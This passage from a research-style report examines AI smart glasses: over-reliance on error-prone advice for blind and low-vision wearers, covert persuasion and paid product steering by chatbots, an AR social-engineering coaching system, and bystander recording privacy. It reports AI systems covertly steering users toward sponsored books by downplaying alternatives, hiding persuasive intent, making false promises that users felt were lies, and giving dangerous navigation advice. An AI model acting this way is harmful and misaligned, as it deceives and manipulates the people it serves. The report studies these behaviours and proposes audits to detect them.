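Warden and colleagues also note that people tend to miss a larger share of a system's failures when it is more reliable. Suppose an update cuts the boiler assistant's error rate from 25% to 5%, but technicians now accept 90% of its wrong suggestions instead of 60%. The share of decisions in which technicians follow wrong advice falls from 15% to 4.5%, a smaller improvement than the fivefold drop in the error rate. The company should therefore measure reliance again after a major update.

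### Wearers who cannot check by looking

A technician can check the assistant's advice by looking at the boiler again, but a blind wearer who asks for the dose on a medicine box often has no comparable check. The over-reliance rate may therefore approach 100% however careful the person is, and the share of decisions that go wrong is then close to the assistant's error rate. People with low vision fall between these two cases, and what they can check depends on the light, the distance and their condition.

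**Medicine labels.** In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, 91.8% of the app's first descriptions contained no invented details, but 34.6% of its answers to questions about text and graphics contained false information. Some mistakes were small but dangerous, such as 200 mg in place of 100 mg. The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone and did not measure how often participants acted on wrong answers.

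GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones also struggle with medicines. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) compares four leading models on 200 real prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics. All four invented content, and they scored 20 to 29 percentage points lower on the list of medicines than on the rest of the sheet. Muse Spark 1.2, from the family of models behind Meta's glasses, invented the least but also attempted the fewest answers. These results may be worse than they would be for printed boxes, because prescriptions can be handwritten. But printed labels can also be hard to read. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an older test in which two reading aids recognised every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

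**Crossings and obstacles.** *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (2026) tests two vision-language models on street images. In the table, a false alarm means that a model reported a hazard that was not in the image.

| Hazard | Missed by Qwen-VL | Missed by Gemma-4 | False alarms, Qwen-VL | False alarms, Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 14% | 46% | 17% | 3% |
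| Obstacles | 47% | 22% | 30% | 54% |
| Construction | 8% | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| Crowding | 10% | 2% | 17% | 41% |

Neither model is safer in every respect. Gemma-4 missed fewer obstacles but warned of obstacles in more than half of the images that had none, and a wearer who hears that many false warnings may start to ignore all warnings. A buyer should therefore ask how often a model misses each type of hazard and how often it gives false warnings about it.

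Special training does not necessarily close the gaps. The small model in *Small yet Assistive* (2026) was trained for low-vision users but detected only 5% of step changes and 66% of moving hazards. Its developers say this is mainly because the training data had too few such examples, and that the system is not reliable enough for blind people to navigate safely on their own.

A tester should also count a correct but late warning as a miss. *VIABench* (2026), a test set made from blind people's own videos, defines a nearby obstacle as one within 1.5 to 2 metres ahead, which a person walking at an ordinary pace reaches in little more than a second. A prompt answer can also be dangerous, as in a synthetic clip from *Omni-Life* (2026) where a model advised a white-cane user to keep moving towards an open manhole.

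*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) describes blind and visually impaired people using ChatGPT's video mode on a phone. ChatGPT's directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. It told one participant it would speak up when a label became readable, but stayed silent while the participant turned the bottle all the way round. After a similar promise, another participant concluded, "It's lying to me." A warning against using the feature for navigation or safety decisions briefly appeared on the screen, but screen-reader users could not access it.

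**Low vision outdoors.** In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 12 people with low vision for at least a week each. Their phone app outlines or colours 21 kinds of object in the live camera picture, including kerbs, cars and crossings. On test images, its recognition model missed 79% of crosswalks, 25% of pedestrians and 17% of cars. Yet every participant's median rating for accuracy was at least 3 out of 5.

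All the participants found errors by comparing the screen with what they could see, which a blind wearer can't do. This check also misses some errors, because people can report only the mistakes they notice. The most worrying mistakes hid a hazard, as when the app coloured a step as part of the pavement. Glasses would free the hand that holds the phone and put the image closer to the line of sight, as several participants wanted, but they would not correct the recognition errors.

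### When imperfect help is better than none

These error rates are not enough to decide whether blind and low-vision people should use such assistants. Without one, a person may have to find a stranger to help, show private post to a neighbour or go without the information. Five participants told Wu and colleagues that NavSight made them more confident and independent when walking alone. One reported that she would otherwise have missed a car turning into a driveway. Nobody reported a fall or injury, though a study of 12 people is too small to rule out a serious risk.

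Gao and colleagues describe a test of LifeInsight, an assistant for everyday visual questions, in which 13 blind and low-vision people succeeded in 63 of 78 attempts (81%). That rate doesn't show how many of the tasks they could have completed without LifeInsight.

Imperfect help is easiest to justify when a mistake does little harm or is easy to discover. A person who opens the wrong tin of soup will find out at once and can open another. Such help is hard to justify for checking a medicine dose or judging a gap in traffic, where the first sign of an error may be an injury. Approval should therefore depend on the task. A blanket ban would take away help with identifying tins, reading post and checking bus numbers to prevent errors that a narrower rule could address.

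### Effects on skill and memory

People can also follow correct instructions without learning the task. *From Following to Understanding* (Zhang, Yan and Suzuki, 2025) had 16 people make coffee and assemble a circuit using step-by-step text in an Apple Vision Pro. In one condition, the headset added short questions, such as how an action affected the result.

People who saw the questions scored significantly higher on a quiz about the tasks. They also succeeded more often (94.8% against 68.8%), but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. In the circuit task, people who had seen the questions felt that they understood less, so self-assessment would have been misleading. Participants trusted the instructions almost completely, with average ratings of 4.94 out of 5 for coffee and 4.5 for the circuit.

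This experiment measured understanding after a single session. It did not test whether regular wearers lose skills they already have or remember less of what they do. The heating company could test this by having technicians do a few repairs without the glasses before the trial and again three months later, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who never had the glasses. The results would matter for safety as well as training if the assistant sometimes fails in a basement with no signal.

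### What reduces over-reliance

Explaining the advice often fails to stop people from following it when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI with 75% accuracy gave participants advice with varying amounts of supporting detail. Across all versions, participants followed 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice. More detail made them follow the AI more often, but it did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

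**Stated uncertainty.** An assistant could say "I'm not sure" or give a percentage. Raees and Papangelis report that showing uncertainty has no effect on appropriate reliance, though that entry is based on one experiment. Stating uncertainty may still help blind wearers, who can then ask someone else. In *Sighted by Default* (2025), a participant complained that an AI filled in what it could not see clearly with information from the internet and did not say so. "The label is blurred, so I can't read the dose" is more useful than "80% sure" because the wearer learns what is missing.

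The review lists cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, as helpful. It does not say how large the effect is or separate pauses from other methods. On glasses, the assistant could ask the technician for a diagnosis before giving its own. This suits a boiler repair but not a street crossing, where the delay could cause harm, and it does little for a blind wearer who cannot form an independent view.

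In dangerous tasks, an assistant can prevent over-reliance on an answer by refusing to give it at the right moment. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, GPT-4o declined 10.8% of the answerable questions, often because the content seemed private, but confidently answered questions about unreadable text.

A separate safety check can work better. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026), such a check on a phone app reduced unsafe outputs from 45 to 1 without removing any correct medicine. But an app can also avoid unsafe outputs by identifying few medicines. The original version found only 8% of the medicines in one set of photos, while a redesigned version found 67%, still with no unsafe output. A buyer should ask how many correct answers remain after refusals, as well as how many wrong ones.

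**Human backup.** A sighted volunteer or trained agent can check an answer through the camera, as the friend did with the cheese. None of these studies measures how much such checks reduce over-reliance on glasses. The closest evidence comes from Raees and Papangelis, who list second opinions as helpful. Human helpers are not always available, take time to answer, and see any private material in view.

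At the railway station that lends glasses to blind passengers, human backup is probably the best choice for lifts, stairs and platform changes, because staff are already on site and know which lift is broken. The glasses could read signs and describe shops without help, but pass any question about a safe route to staff. They should refuse to say when it is safe to cross the tracks or a road, and should tell the passenger about this limit aloud at the start of the loan. The station should also time staff replies during its busiest hour, since a passenger left waiting on a crowded platform may go back to asking the assistant.

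## Testing for hidden persuasion and paid steering

Biased advice can be harder to notice than wrong advice, because every statement in it may be true. Suppose the shopper with the nut allergy asks which cereal bar to buy, and the assistant recommends one whose maker has paid for the mention. The bar is free of nuts, but the assistant doesn't mention a cheaper bar on the same shelf that is just as safe. Reading the ingredients on the packet wouldn't reveal the payment to the shopper.

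Covert persuasion is an attempt to change someone's views or choices while hiding its purpose or sponsor. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether an assistant in glasses can persuade the wearer. One of the human studies that Gao and colleagues list had five pairs of people talk while using face filters, but it examined privacy and control, not persuasion. Most of the evidence therefore comes from text chat on a computer or phone.

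### The case that glasses could manipulate their wearers

Louis Rosenberg, who worked on augmented reality in the early 1990s, uses a thermostat to explain the concern in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026). A thermostat measures the temperature of a house, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. In his analogy, a person replaces the house and a sponsor's aim replaces the target temperature. A billboard can only try to influence a person, but this system also detects the person's reaction, adjusts its approach and repeats these steps until it succeeds.

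Glasses could supply this loop with unusually good information. They can detect where the wearer is, how the wearer's voice sounds, what is in front of them and who is with them. Devices with eye tracking or a heart-rate sensor could add clues about mood.

Rosenberg argues that an AI would have a much greater advantage over a wearer than a good salesperson has over a customer, although both watch the person and adjust their approach. The company could record what persuaded a wearer over hundreds of conversations, while the wearer seemed to meet a different character each time. The AI could estimate the wearer's feelings, but the wearer would learn nothing from the emotion in its synthetic voice. The AI could also cite more facts than anyone can check on the spot. People who depend on an assistant all day might defer to it.

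A display also makes it possible to pass an advert off as part of the real world. Rosenberg explains this through distal attribution, the tendency to perceive a sensation as coming from the outside world. When a walker's stick sinks into mud, the walker feels pressure in the hand but perceives soft ground at the tip of the stick. A virtual object can seem real in the same way if its position, timing and response to movement all fit the surroundings. Rosenberg cites early research in which a delay of 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could spoil the effect. Picture quality matters less. Dim furniture in a dark room still seems real, but a sharply drawn virtual table stops seeming real when a person's leg passes through it.

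Rosenberg expects two kinds of advert to exploit this. A virtual product placement is a sponsored object or event added to the wearer's surroundings, such as a passer-by whose team jersey advertises a nearby sports bar. It might be shown only to fans of that team. A virtual spokesperson is a simulated character who promotes something in conversation. A display could also brighten the aisle with the expensive products, or draw a construction fence over a homeless encampment.

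In Rosenberg's main example, a simulated couple appears at the next table in a coffeehouse while the wearer is looking away. They chat about their new car. They talk more about performance if the wearer's eyes and expression show interest in the engine, and they stop discussing the sound system if the wearer's attention fades. The wearer believes the conversation is real and never learns that a car company paid for it.

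The coffeehouse scenario is a forecast. Headsets such as the Vision Pro and Quest 3 can already keep virtual objects fixed in a room, but Rosenberg accepts that today's smart glasses only annotate the view. The chapter has no data on how much such a loop would influence anyone, and the two films it describes are fiction. A spoken version needs much less technology. An assistant in ordinary camera glasses could hear a wearer hesitate over a product and try a different argument for it. Experiments with chatbots give some idea of how well that might work, although none of those described here used the person's face or tone of voice.

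### Sponsored books in a shopping chat

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

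| Condition | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first, neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

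Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

Switching from a search page to a neutral chatbot made little difference to the rate, but instructing the chatbot to persuade users more than doubled it. When the chatbot also had to hide its intent, the rate was lower but still about 14 percentage points above the neutral chatbot's. Covert persuasion therefore changed the choice of roughly one person in seven, and only 14.6% of people who used the covert chatbot reported noticing any bias.

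The label and warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This does not prove that labels are useless, since a rough 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a 12.5-point reduction to a 1-point increase. But even a 12.5-point reduction would leave the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than the neutral one. The team also recruited the two groups separately, the unlabelled one in January and the labelled one in February.

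The models steered users in large part by making the unsponsored books less attractive. The two tactics most strongly associated with a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them in a few flat words. Outright false claims were rare. The association may not be causal, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, but it suggests that checking a recommendation for false statements would miss most of the steering.

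The stakes were low. In each condition, between 61% and 70% of participants gave up their book for one dollar when offered the trade, so many probably cared little which book they had picked. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone buying a hearing aid would have more reason to compare prices and read reviews.

### Political argument, covert and open

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion in conditions much closer to everyday use. They gave registered voters four weeks to get used to a chatbot they had built, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.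 The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert argument would shift support by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21.

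The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of its group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the subject came up, the sentences naming it usually totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The argument's rarity does not fully explain the small effect, because even people who received it at least once moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch and would lose customers.

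AI can be very persuasive in open conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The AI moved people's views on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In another test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional fundraiser.

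Much of this advantage seems to come from how much information the AI gives. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

A spoken assistant would probably lose some of the advantage too, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, and few people would listen that long in a shop. But the slowed AI still matched coached elite debaters, so short answers do not make an assistant harmless.

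The AI's effect on policy views also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the team surveyed again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about opinions, but less so about purchases, because a seller needs the effect to last only until the customer pays.

### Why shopping may be easier to steer

The book and basic-income results are compatible because the experiments put people in different situations. Every participant in the book experiment wanted a recommendation, had several similar options and chose within minutes. In the basic-income experiment, the chatbot had to slip an argument against an existing view into a conversation about something else, and days or weeks could pass before the next survey. Among people whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations,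 about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison is not causal, but it is consistent with the effect of a passing remark fading quickly.

Glasses could give an assistant far more opportunities to sell. When the wearer looks at a shelf, the camera shows the assistant which products they are choosing between, and a question like "Which of these is best?" invites a recommendation. A proactive assistant could recommend a product without being asked. Opportunities for political persuasion might increase too, because the camera also captures posters and newspaper headlines. However, wearers would soon notice an assistant that kept bringing up a political topic such as tax policy.

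A chatbot with more openings to persuade people may not change their views more. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views did not change more. Both averages are so low that we can infer little from them about the effect of ten openings a day.

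Paid steering could affect blind wearers most, because they may learn only of the products the assistant mentions, while sighted shoppers can also see the ones it leaves out. This puts blind shoppers in a position much closer to that of the people choosing books through a chatbot.

### Persuading the person opposite

A wearer can also use the assistant to manipulate someone else. *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering Attacks* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAR, a system that coaches the wearer of RayNeo X2 display glasses to win a stranger's trust. It matches the stranger to a profile compiled from public posts and suggests what to say. In one example, the wearer congratulates "Jonny" on graduating, brings up a video game he probably likes, and mentions having attended the same university.

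The system took an average of 43 seconds to produce the profile, so an attacker would have to wait before approaching. After that, each suggestion took about three seconds, which is short enough to go unnoticed in the pauses of a conversation.

Sixty people, aged 23 to 62, took turns as attacker and target in settings such as coffee shops and networking events. After a conversation with SEAR, 93.3% said they would definitely or probably open a photo link from the other person, and 85% said they would take a phone call. On average, they rated their experience 4.73 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for a conversation without technology.

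The 93.3% figure reflects stated intentions, since nobody had to decide whether to open a suspicious link. Bi and colleagues also report these intentions only for SEAR, so we can't tell how many people would have given the same answer after a pleasant chat without it. Because participants played both roles, they knew the technology was meant to win them over. Some may have answered as helpful volunteers in an approved study, where a link from a fellow participant seemed safe.

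The trust figures in the paper's text also don't match its chart. The text says 76.7% of people rated their trust at 4 or 5 after the conversation, but the chart's percentages for those ratings add up to 93.4%. The text also compares the 76.7% with the 26.7% who chose only the top rating beforehand, whereas the chart gives 55% for ratings of 4 or 5. The chart's rise from 55% to 93.4% is still large, but the printed survey questions for "before" and "after" have identical wording.

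The number of conversations is also unclear. The preprint, Bi, Ye and colleagues (2025), describes three kinds of conversation and the published version describes four, yet both report a total of 180 conversations with 60 people. SEAR is good evidence that glasses can deliver this kind of coaching during a real conversation, but how much the coaching adds beyond the effect of a friendly manner is unknown.

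### Whether requests to the assistant feed advertising

For ordinary wearers, the risk of paid steering depends on how the maker earns its money. Meta (2025) announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI, including spoken ones, to choose the posts and adverts they see. Someone who talks about hiking might get adverts for hiking boots. Meta says it does not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, political views and sexual orientation to choose adverts.

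The change covers the glasses. According to Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*, "AI at Meta" includes the AI features on Ray-Ban glasses, and the prompts Meta collects can include media as well as words. Those prompts could therefore include a photo sent with a question. The shopper's question about nuts may fall under the health exclusion, but a photo of the shelf also records which brands the shopper was considering. Meta did not explain in its announcement how it would treat the two together.

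A wearer could easily miss this. Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) took effect in July 2025, before the change. It says Meta stores voice recordings by default, generally for up to a year, to improve its products, but it does not mention adverts.

Requests made through Meta's glasses can influence adverts elsewhere, but none of these documents describes adverts in the glasses' own answers or display. Meta's examples are of adverts and posts on its apps. The revised policy could still allow adverts on the glasses, because it also provides for personalised adverts within Meta's AI features, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025).

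Meta also earns money from subscriptions. It has begun charging for advanced AI features, including some on its glasses (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta will charge for access to advanced AI features*). Paying customers should not assume that a subscription rules out sponsored recommendations. Buyers of glasses from Meta, Samsung, Google or Snap should get written answers on whether requests affect adverts, whether anyone can pay to appear in an answer, and how the wearer would know.

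### An audit for paid steering

Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can look for it there. A consumer organisation could test whether a pair of glasses favours brands that pay by photographing shelves of four similar products through the glasses and asking the assistant which one to buy. In a randomly chosen half of the trials, the supplier would switch on a sponsorship deal for one of the four products. The people scoring the answers would not know which trials these were.

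The comparison without a sponsor is essential because a model may favor a famous brand that its training data mention often. With four products, chance would give each one 25% of the recommendations, but the famous brand might get 40% without any payment. A rise when the sponsorship is switched on would therefore be evidence of payment, rather than a score above 25%.

The number of trials depends on the smallest rise worth detecting. For a rate of p₁ without the sponsor and p₂ with it, the usual approximation for each arm is:

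n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 25% to 30%:

n = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

The organisation would need about 1,250 trials with the sponsor and 1,250 without. Detecting a rise to 40%, close to the covert effect in the book experiment, would take only about 150 trials in each group, but detecting a rise to 26% would take about 30,000 in each. A small audit that finds no steering therefore rules out only large effects.

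As in the tests of misleading signs, testers should vary the scenes, using many shelves, products and wordings, and run every scene through both arms. If they test 20 brands separately at the 5% level, they should expect about one false alarm, so any brand that stands out needs a second test with new scenes.

Besides the recommended product, testers should record how many words and caveats each product gets and which products the assistant leaves out. Recording only the recommendation would miss the tactics that the models used to promote books. Testers should also check the facts themselves rather than ask wearers whether the answer seemed honest. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

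Testers can also test Rosenberg's loop directly. They can reject the first suggestion and see whether the assistant keeps returning to the sponsor with new arguments. Actors can ask the same question in calm, hurried and anxious voices. The organisation can compare a new account with one that has months of history, because steering based on a personal profile might not appear on the new one.

On display glasses, the testers need a recording of everything the display draws, since nobody else in the shop can see it.

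If the supplier refuses to provide a switch, the organisation could run the same scenes before and after a brand announces a deal, using brands without a deal as a comparison. This evidence is weaker because a model update in the same week could also change the answers. A large buyer can avoid the problem by requiring the switch and access to the model's standing instructions in the contract.

An audit can show whether an assistant's answers are biased, but measuring how many wearers would follow them takes an experiment with people. Such an experiment must be very large to detect a small effect. Detecting a shift of 0.034 standard deviations would take about 13,600 people in each group if the researchers did not adjust for participants' earlier views. It therefore makes sense to audit the answers first and recruit people only if the answers are biased.

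### Labels, visible markings and bans

Labels are a simple, honest measure, and in the book experiment they roughly doubled the detection score, from 17.9% to 35.1%, but they had much less effect on what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the label on the book but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. A spoken label might work better if it came before the recommendation and named the interest at stake, for example "The maker of this bar pays us to suggest it." These studies did not test that wording, and it would need to be just as clear to a wearer who cannot see a screen.

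Rosenberg proposes that virtual product placements glow or shimmer so nobody mistakes them for real objects, and that virtual spokespersons look distinct from people and name their sponsor. This would address the couple in the coffeehouse, but not an assistant that recommends a real product on a shelf. A shimmering object could also distract someone about to cross a road. Such a rule needs to be in place before display glasses can draw convincing objects, but it would do little for wearers of camera glasses.

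Rosenberg's most direct proposal is to ban feedback loops in which an AI uses a person's reactions to become more persuasive. A ban on using emotional reactions for advertising would be a sensible precaution, and wearers would lose little as long as the assistant could still slow down for someone who sounds frightened. But in the book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after a chatbot tried to persuade them through text alone. A ban limited to faces, voices and heart rates would not cover that method, and extending it to anything the customer says would rule out ordinary sales conversations.

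Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, which addresses the cause most directly. The model that answers the wearer would receive no information about who pays. Any adverts would come from a separate system, which would add them after the answer and announce them as adverts. The main cost is lost income, which the maker may recover through a higher price or a subscription.

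An organisation buying glasses for blind shoppers could write this separation into the contract and repeat the audit after every major update, whatever the law on manipulation requires. Because these shoppers cannot see the rest of the shelf, the organisation should also require the assistant to name the other suitable products before recommending one.

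## Letting bystanders know that they are being recorded

Most of the risks discussed so far fall on wearers, who chose to put the glasses on. The people around them made no such choice and may not know that a camera is present. Filming with a phone normally requires raising and pointing it, which gives others a chance to object or move away. A wearer can start recording with a spoken command or a touch on the frame while looking at people as usual.

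When Google faced this objection in 2013, Glass's product director, Steve Lee, replied, "If I'm recording you, I have to stare at you," according to TechYes' *Google on Glass privacy*. But people also look at each other when they talk, so bystanders can't tell from a steady gaze whether they are being filmed. Private Internet Access' *How putting artificial intelligence in Google Glass-like systems* reports that a later version of Glass for businesses added a red light that came on during video recording.

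### Covert filming in 2026

*Women filmed in secret for social media content* (Stazicker, BBC, January 2026) describes men who approach women while wearing smart glasses and then post the videos on TikTok and Instagram. In a case the BBC reported later, a man filmed a woman shopping in London, and the video drew tens of thousands of views. When she wanted it removed, she was asked to pay, according to Gizmodo's *Extortion Using Smart Glasses Is a Thing Now*.

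*Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (University of Sydney, 2026) gives early findings from a study of 350 public Instagram videos from 2023 to 2026, many of them linked to "pick-up artist" communities. In a subset of videos filmed covertly from the wearer's viewpoint, the researchers classed about 60% of the encounters as potential harassment. In about 43% of the videos analysed, the women also received abusive comments, and some commenters revealed personal details.

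These percentages show that the harm can continue long after the meeting. They do not measure how often ordinary wearers harass anyone, because the researchers chose videos from a community built around approaching women. The platforms' moderation systems look for nudity or threats, so they tend to miss these videos, which often look like normal conversations.

Prosecutors in Paris are investigating similar complaints, according to Tech Times UK's *'Like He Had Betrayed My Confidence'* (2026). British MPs debated the subject in November (Hansard, *Violence against Women and Girls*, 2026). The targets include homeless people as well as women. In *How smart glasses are being used to exploit homeless people*, Elton (2026) describes influencers filming people who live on the street.

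### How the makers have responded

Meta argues that its glasses are more open about filming than phones, which people already carry and can film with almost anywhere. It told the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that, "unlike smartphones", the glasses have a light that comes on when the user captures content, The Brussels Times reports. The comparison is partly fair, since a phone can also film discreetly. But a phone pointed at someone throughout a conversation is hard to miss, and glasses have to rely on a small light instead.

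Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) reports that the company widened the recording light on its glasses from 0.9 to 2 millimetres, giving it nearly five times the area, and made it blink. It also describes how the glasses block filming when something covers the light. Samsung's glasses have one light facing outwards and another facing the wearer, and they stop recording when the wearer takes them off, according to Simons's *Here's how Samsung's smart glasses will keep perverts away (hopefully)* (2026).

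404 Media reported in 2025 that some owners were modifying Meta's glasses to disable the recording light, and Meta closed a separate loophole in August 2026. Such fixes make casual misuse harder, but they cannot guarantee that the camera is off when the light is off. They also don't protect bystanders from other makers' glasses that have weaker safeguards.

Google described its own design on 12 November 2026, four weeks before the glasses it developed with Samsung were due to go on sale. Izadi (2026), in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*, presents face redaction, indicator lights and encryption as the main protections. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, gives the details:

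- The light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery, and sensors are designed to block capture if someone covers or tampers with it.
- If a question to Gemini needs the camera, the glasses are meant to hide the faces of people nearby before the model receives the picture.
- Directional microphones focus on the wearer's voice by default.
- Wearers must agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms.
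- Google's app store bans apps that change how the light behaves, and its advertising rules forbid promoting products that hide or disable recording lights.

Pogorelec notes that the tamper detection, redaction and voice focus are so far design intentions, and advises testing them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. The redaction also doesn't apply to photos and videos that the wearer saves, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, a republished CNN report. This is a large gap because those are the recordings that end up on Instagram.

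### What bystanders want and what wearers will offer

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed comparison of the two groups, surveyed 232 wearers and 293 bystanders in China. The "wearers" included people who might buy camera glasses, and only 23.3% of that group had ever owned or used them. All participants first learned what the glasses do and where the recording light is.

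Participants then imagined six situations: a travel video in the street with companions, a shopping mall among strangers, a meeting with colleagues, a hospital consultation, a private party with friends, and a workout in a gym. They answered on scales from 1 to 7. Wearers considered recording fairly reasonable in the street (5.92) and slightly reasonable in the gym (4.17). Across all six situations, concern about privacy averaged 5.07 for bystanders and 4.59 for wearers.

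Between 65% and 90% of bystanders, depending on the situation, said they would do something about the recording. Most often they would avoid the camera (52% to 80%). Fewer would ask the wearer to stop (26% to 51%), and at most 13% would complain to an authority. In the meeting, 35% would accept being recorded, compared with 10% to 15% elsewhere. Bystanders may therefore object to recording even when a venue receives no complaints.

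Wang and colleagues also asked about five kinds of information and five protective measures. The information covered the recording's purpose, content, sharing, storage time and any use of AI. The measures were advance notice, face blurring, a ban on uploading, automatic deletion and prior consent. Across all the situations, bystanders wanted significantly more than wearers would offer on only two of the ten items, prior consent and information about sharing.

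The gaps were widest in the gym, at 1.04 points for sharing, 0.98 for content, 0.81 for consent and 0.71 for notice. Wang and colleagues call the overall gap a "persistent chasm", which seems too strong for differences of about one point on a seven-point scale. The pattern of the gaps is more useful than their size, because it shows that bystanders and wearers disagree most about who controls the recording. A recording light does not give bystanders any control.

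Neither group thought much of the light, as the next table shows.

| Opinion | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| The light is sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| It is too small and easy to overlook | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| It is hard to see in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| It means nothing to people who don't know the device | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Someone can block it on purpose | 41.3% | 30.6% |
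| A sound should be added | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| A stronger visual signal should be added | 60.8% | 47.4% |
| Nearby phones should receive a notification | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The wearer should tell people | 34.5% | 59.7% |

The paper also reports that only 6.1% of bystanders and 18.5% of wearers believed a light alone was enough. These figures are hard to reconcile with the first row unless the questions were worded differently, so the safer conclusion is that most people in both groups wanted more than a light.

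### Four trade-offs among twelve technologies

In a second study, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and someone who used camera glasses. The participants rated twelve protective technologies from descriptions and mock-ups. The interviews revealed four trade-offs.

The options for announcing a recording were a ring of light around the lens, a sound, an outward-facing display and a message to nearby phones. Signals strong enough to notice also disturbed people. One user called a loud voice during photography awkward, and another would not buy glasses with an outward display because of how they looked. Users rated the protection offered by the ring of light at 5.7 out of 7, but the researchers rated it only 3.9.

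Bystanders could refuse recording with a hand gesture, wear a marker, broadcast a preference from their phone, or answer a permission request in an app. Each method gives them some control but makes them do the work. Users scored the permission app 5.8 for protection and 2.6 for convenience. One user explained that at a tourist site they might have to negotiate with 100 people and would miss the moment they wanted to capture.

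The glasses could automatically blur faces or stop recording in sensitive places, which would protect bystanders but give wearers less control. The automatic stop received the highest protection scores of any measure, 6.8 from researchers and 6.0 from users. However, some participants felt that compulsory limits would make the glasses a deliberately crippled product.

Two measures could make recording more accountable, but both would require people to give up personal information. Recordings could carry a watermark that identifies the device, which would require wearers to register under their real names. Platforms could also notify people whose faces appear in a video, but bystanders would first have to hand over pictures of their faces, and one researcher warned of "an extremely dangerous dataset".

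Preferences depended heavily on the place. For public spaces, 80% of each group chose the ring of light, and no user chose gestures. For places such as gyms and changing rooms, 60% to 70% chose the automatic stop. Wang and colleagues therefore propose glasses that adjust their protections to the setting, though they have not built them.

The participants in both studies were mostly young and well educated, and all were in China. They also reported what they would do or prefer in imagined situations, so the results are weak evidence of how people behave when they meet someone wearing the glasses.

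### Whether people notice the light

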